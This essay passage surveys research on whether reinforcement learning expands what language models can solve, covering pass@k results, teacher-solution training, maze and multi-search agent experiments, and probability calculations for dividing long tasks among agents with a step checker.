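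A model often learns nothing from ordinary training on problems above its height. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that a common method compares each try with the average of its group. If one of eight tries succeeds, it scores 1 against an average of 0.125, so training reinforces it. If all eight fail, every try scores 0 against an average of 0, and the model doesn't change. Problems above a model's height are the most likely to have no successful tries.

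To get past this, Cai and colleagues gave each model a few of a teacher model's worked solutions to problems near its limit, then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. Both results fit Thorndike and colleagues' view that nothing replaces height "save itself", since the new solutions came from another system that could already produce them.

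*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) provides a counterexample. It tested a model that works with images on mazes of at least five steps and two turns. The base model solved none of them, even with 512 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 10 percent of the mazes with two turns, and the length of path it could handle rose from two steps to about six. Practice can apparently extend a skill to longer versions of a task that the model used to fail every time. The trained model still reached a limit at around eight steps and four turns.

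*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that training first narrows what a model can solve and later widens it. This timing doesn't match the other results. Yue and colleagues found that coverage was still falling after 450 steps, and Chen and colleagues found that most newly solved problems appeared early and losses accumulated afterwards. Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so even a settled answer might not apply to those systems.

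### Long runs and divided work

Many short attempts can't always replace one long attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, illustrate this with a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent that doesn't know the film has to search for the director's name and then search for that person. If each run allows only one search, a thousand runs are no better than one, because the results of one run don't carry over to another.

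They therefore measured success against both the number of runs and the number of searches allowed in each run. With 64 runs of up to five searches, a base model solved 77 of 100 chained questions at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. The two models were about equal with a few runs, but the trained model pulled ahead as the number of runs grew. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. A third version, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same practice questions, solved only 73.

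Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach agents to solve problems that were previously out of reach, but the sample is small for that conclusion. If training had made no difference, the six questions whose outcomes changed would split five to one or more unevenly about 22 percent of the time. The argument about chained searches doesn't depend on that result, because two easy searches in the right order can answer a question that no number of single searches can.

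Results from other long tasks are mixed. Longer runs helped GPT-5.5 on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but on RE-Bench, extra time helped human experts much more than it helped the AI agents of 2024.

A team of agents can also divide a long task into steps and check each one before moving on. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. A single run succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time, and three runs raise the chance of at least one success to only 1.8 percent. If a perfect checker examines every step, and the agent can try each step up to three times, the chance of finishing rises to 98.8 percent. The team can therefore do a task that the agent alone almost always fails, even though the agent is no better at any single step.

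If the checker misses one faulty step in ten, the chance falls to about 59 percent, because a single missed mistake ruins the task. The calculation also assumes that someone has already divided the task into steps the agent can do. In the film director example, the steps are obvious from the question. For an unsolved problem in mathematics, finding the steps may be most of the work, and if no agent on the team can find them, adding more agents of the same kind may not help.
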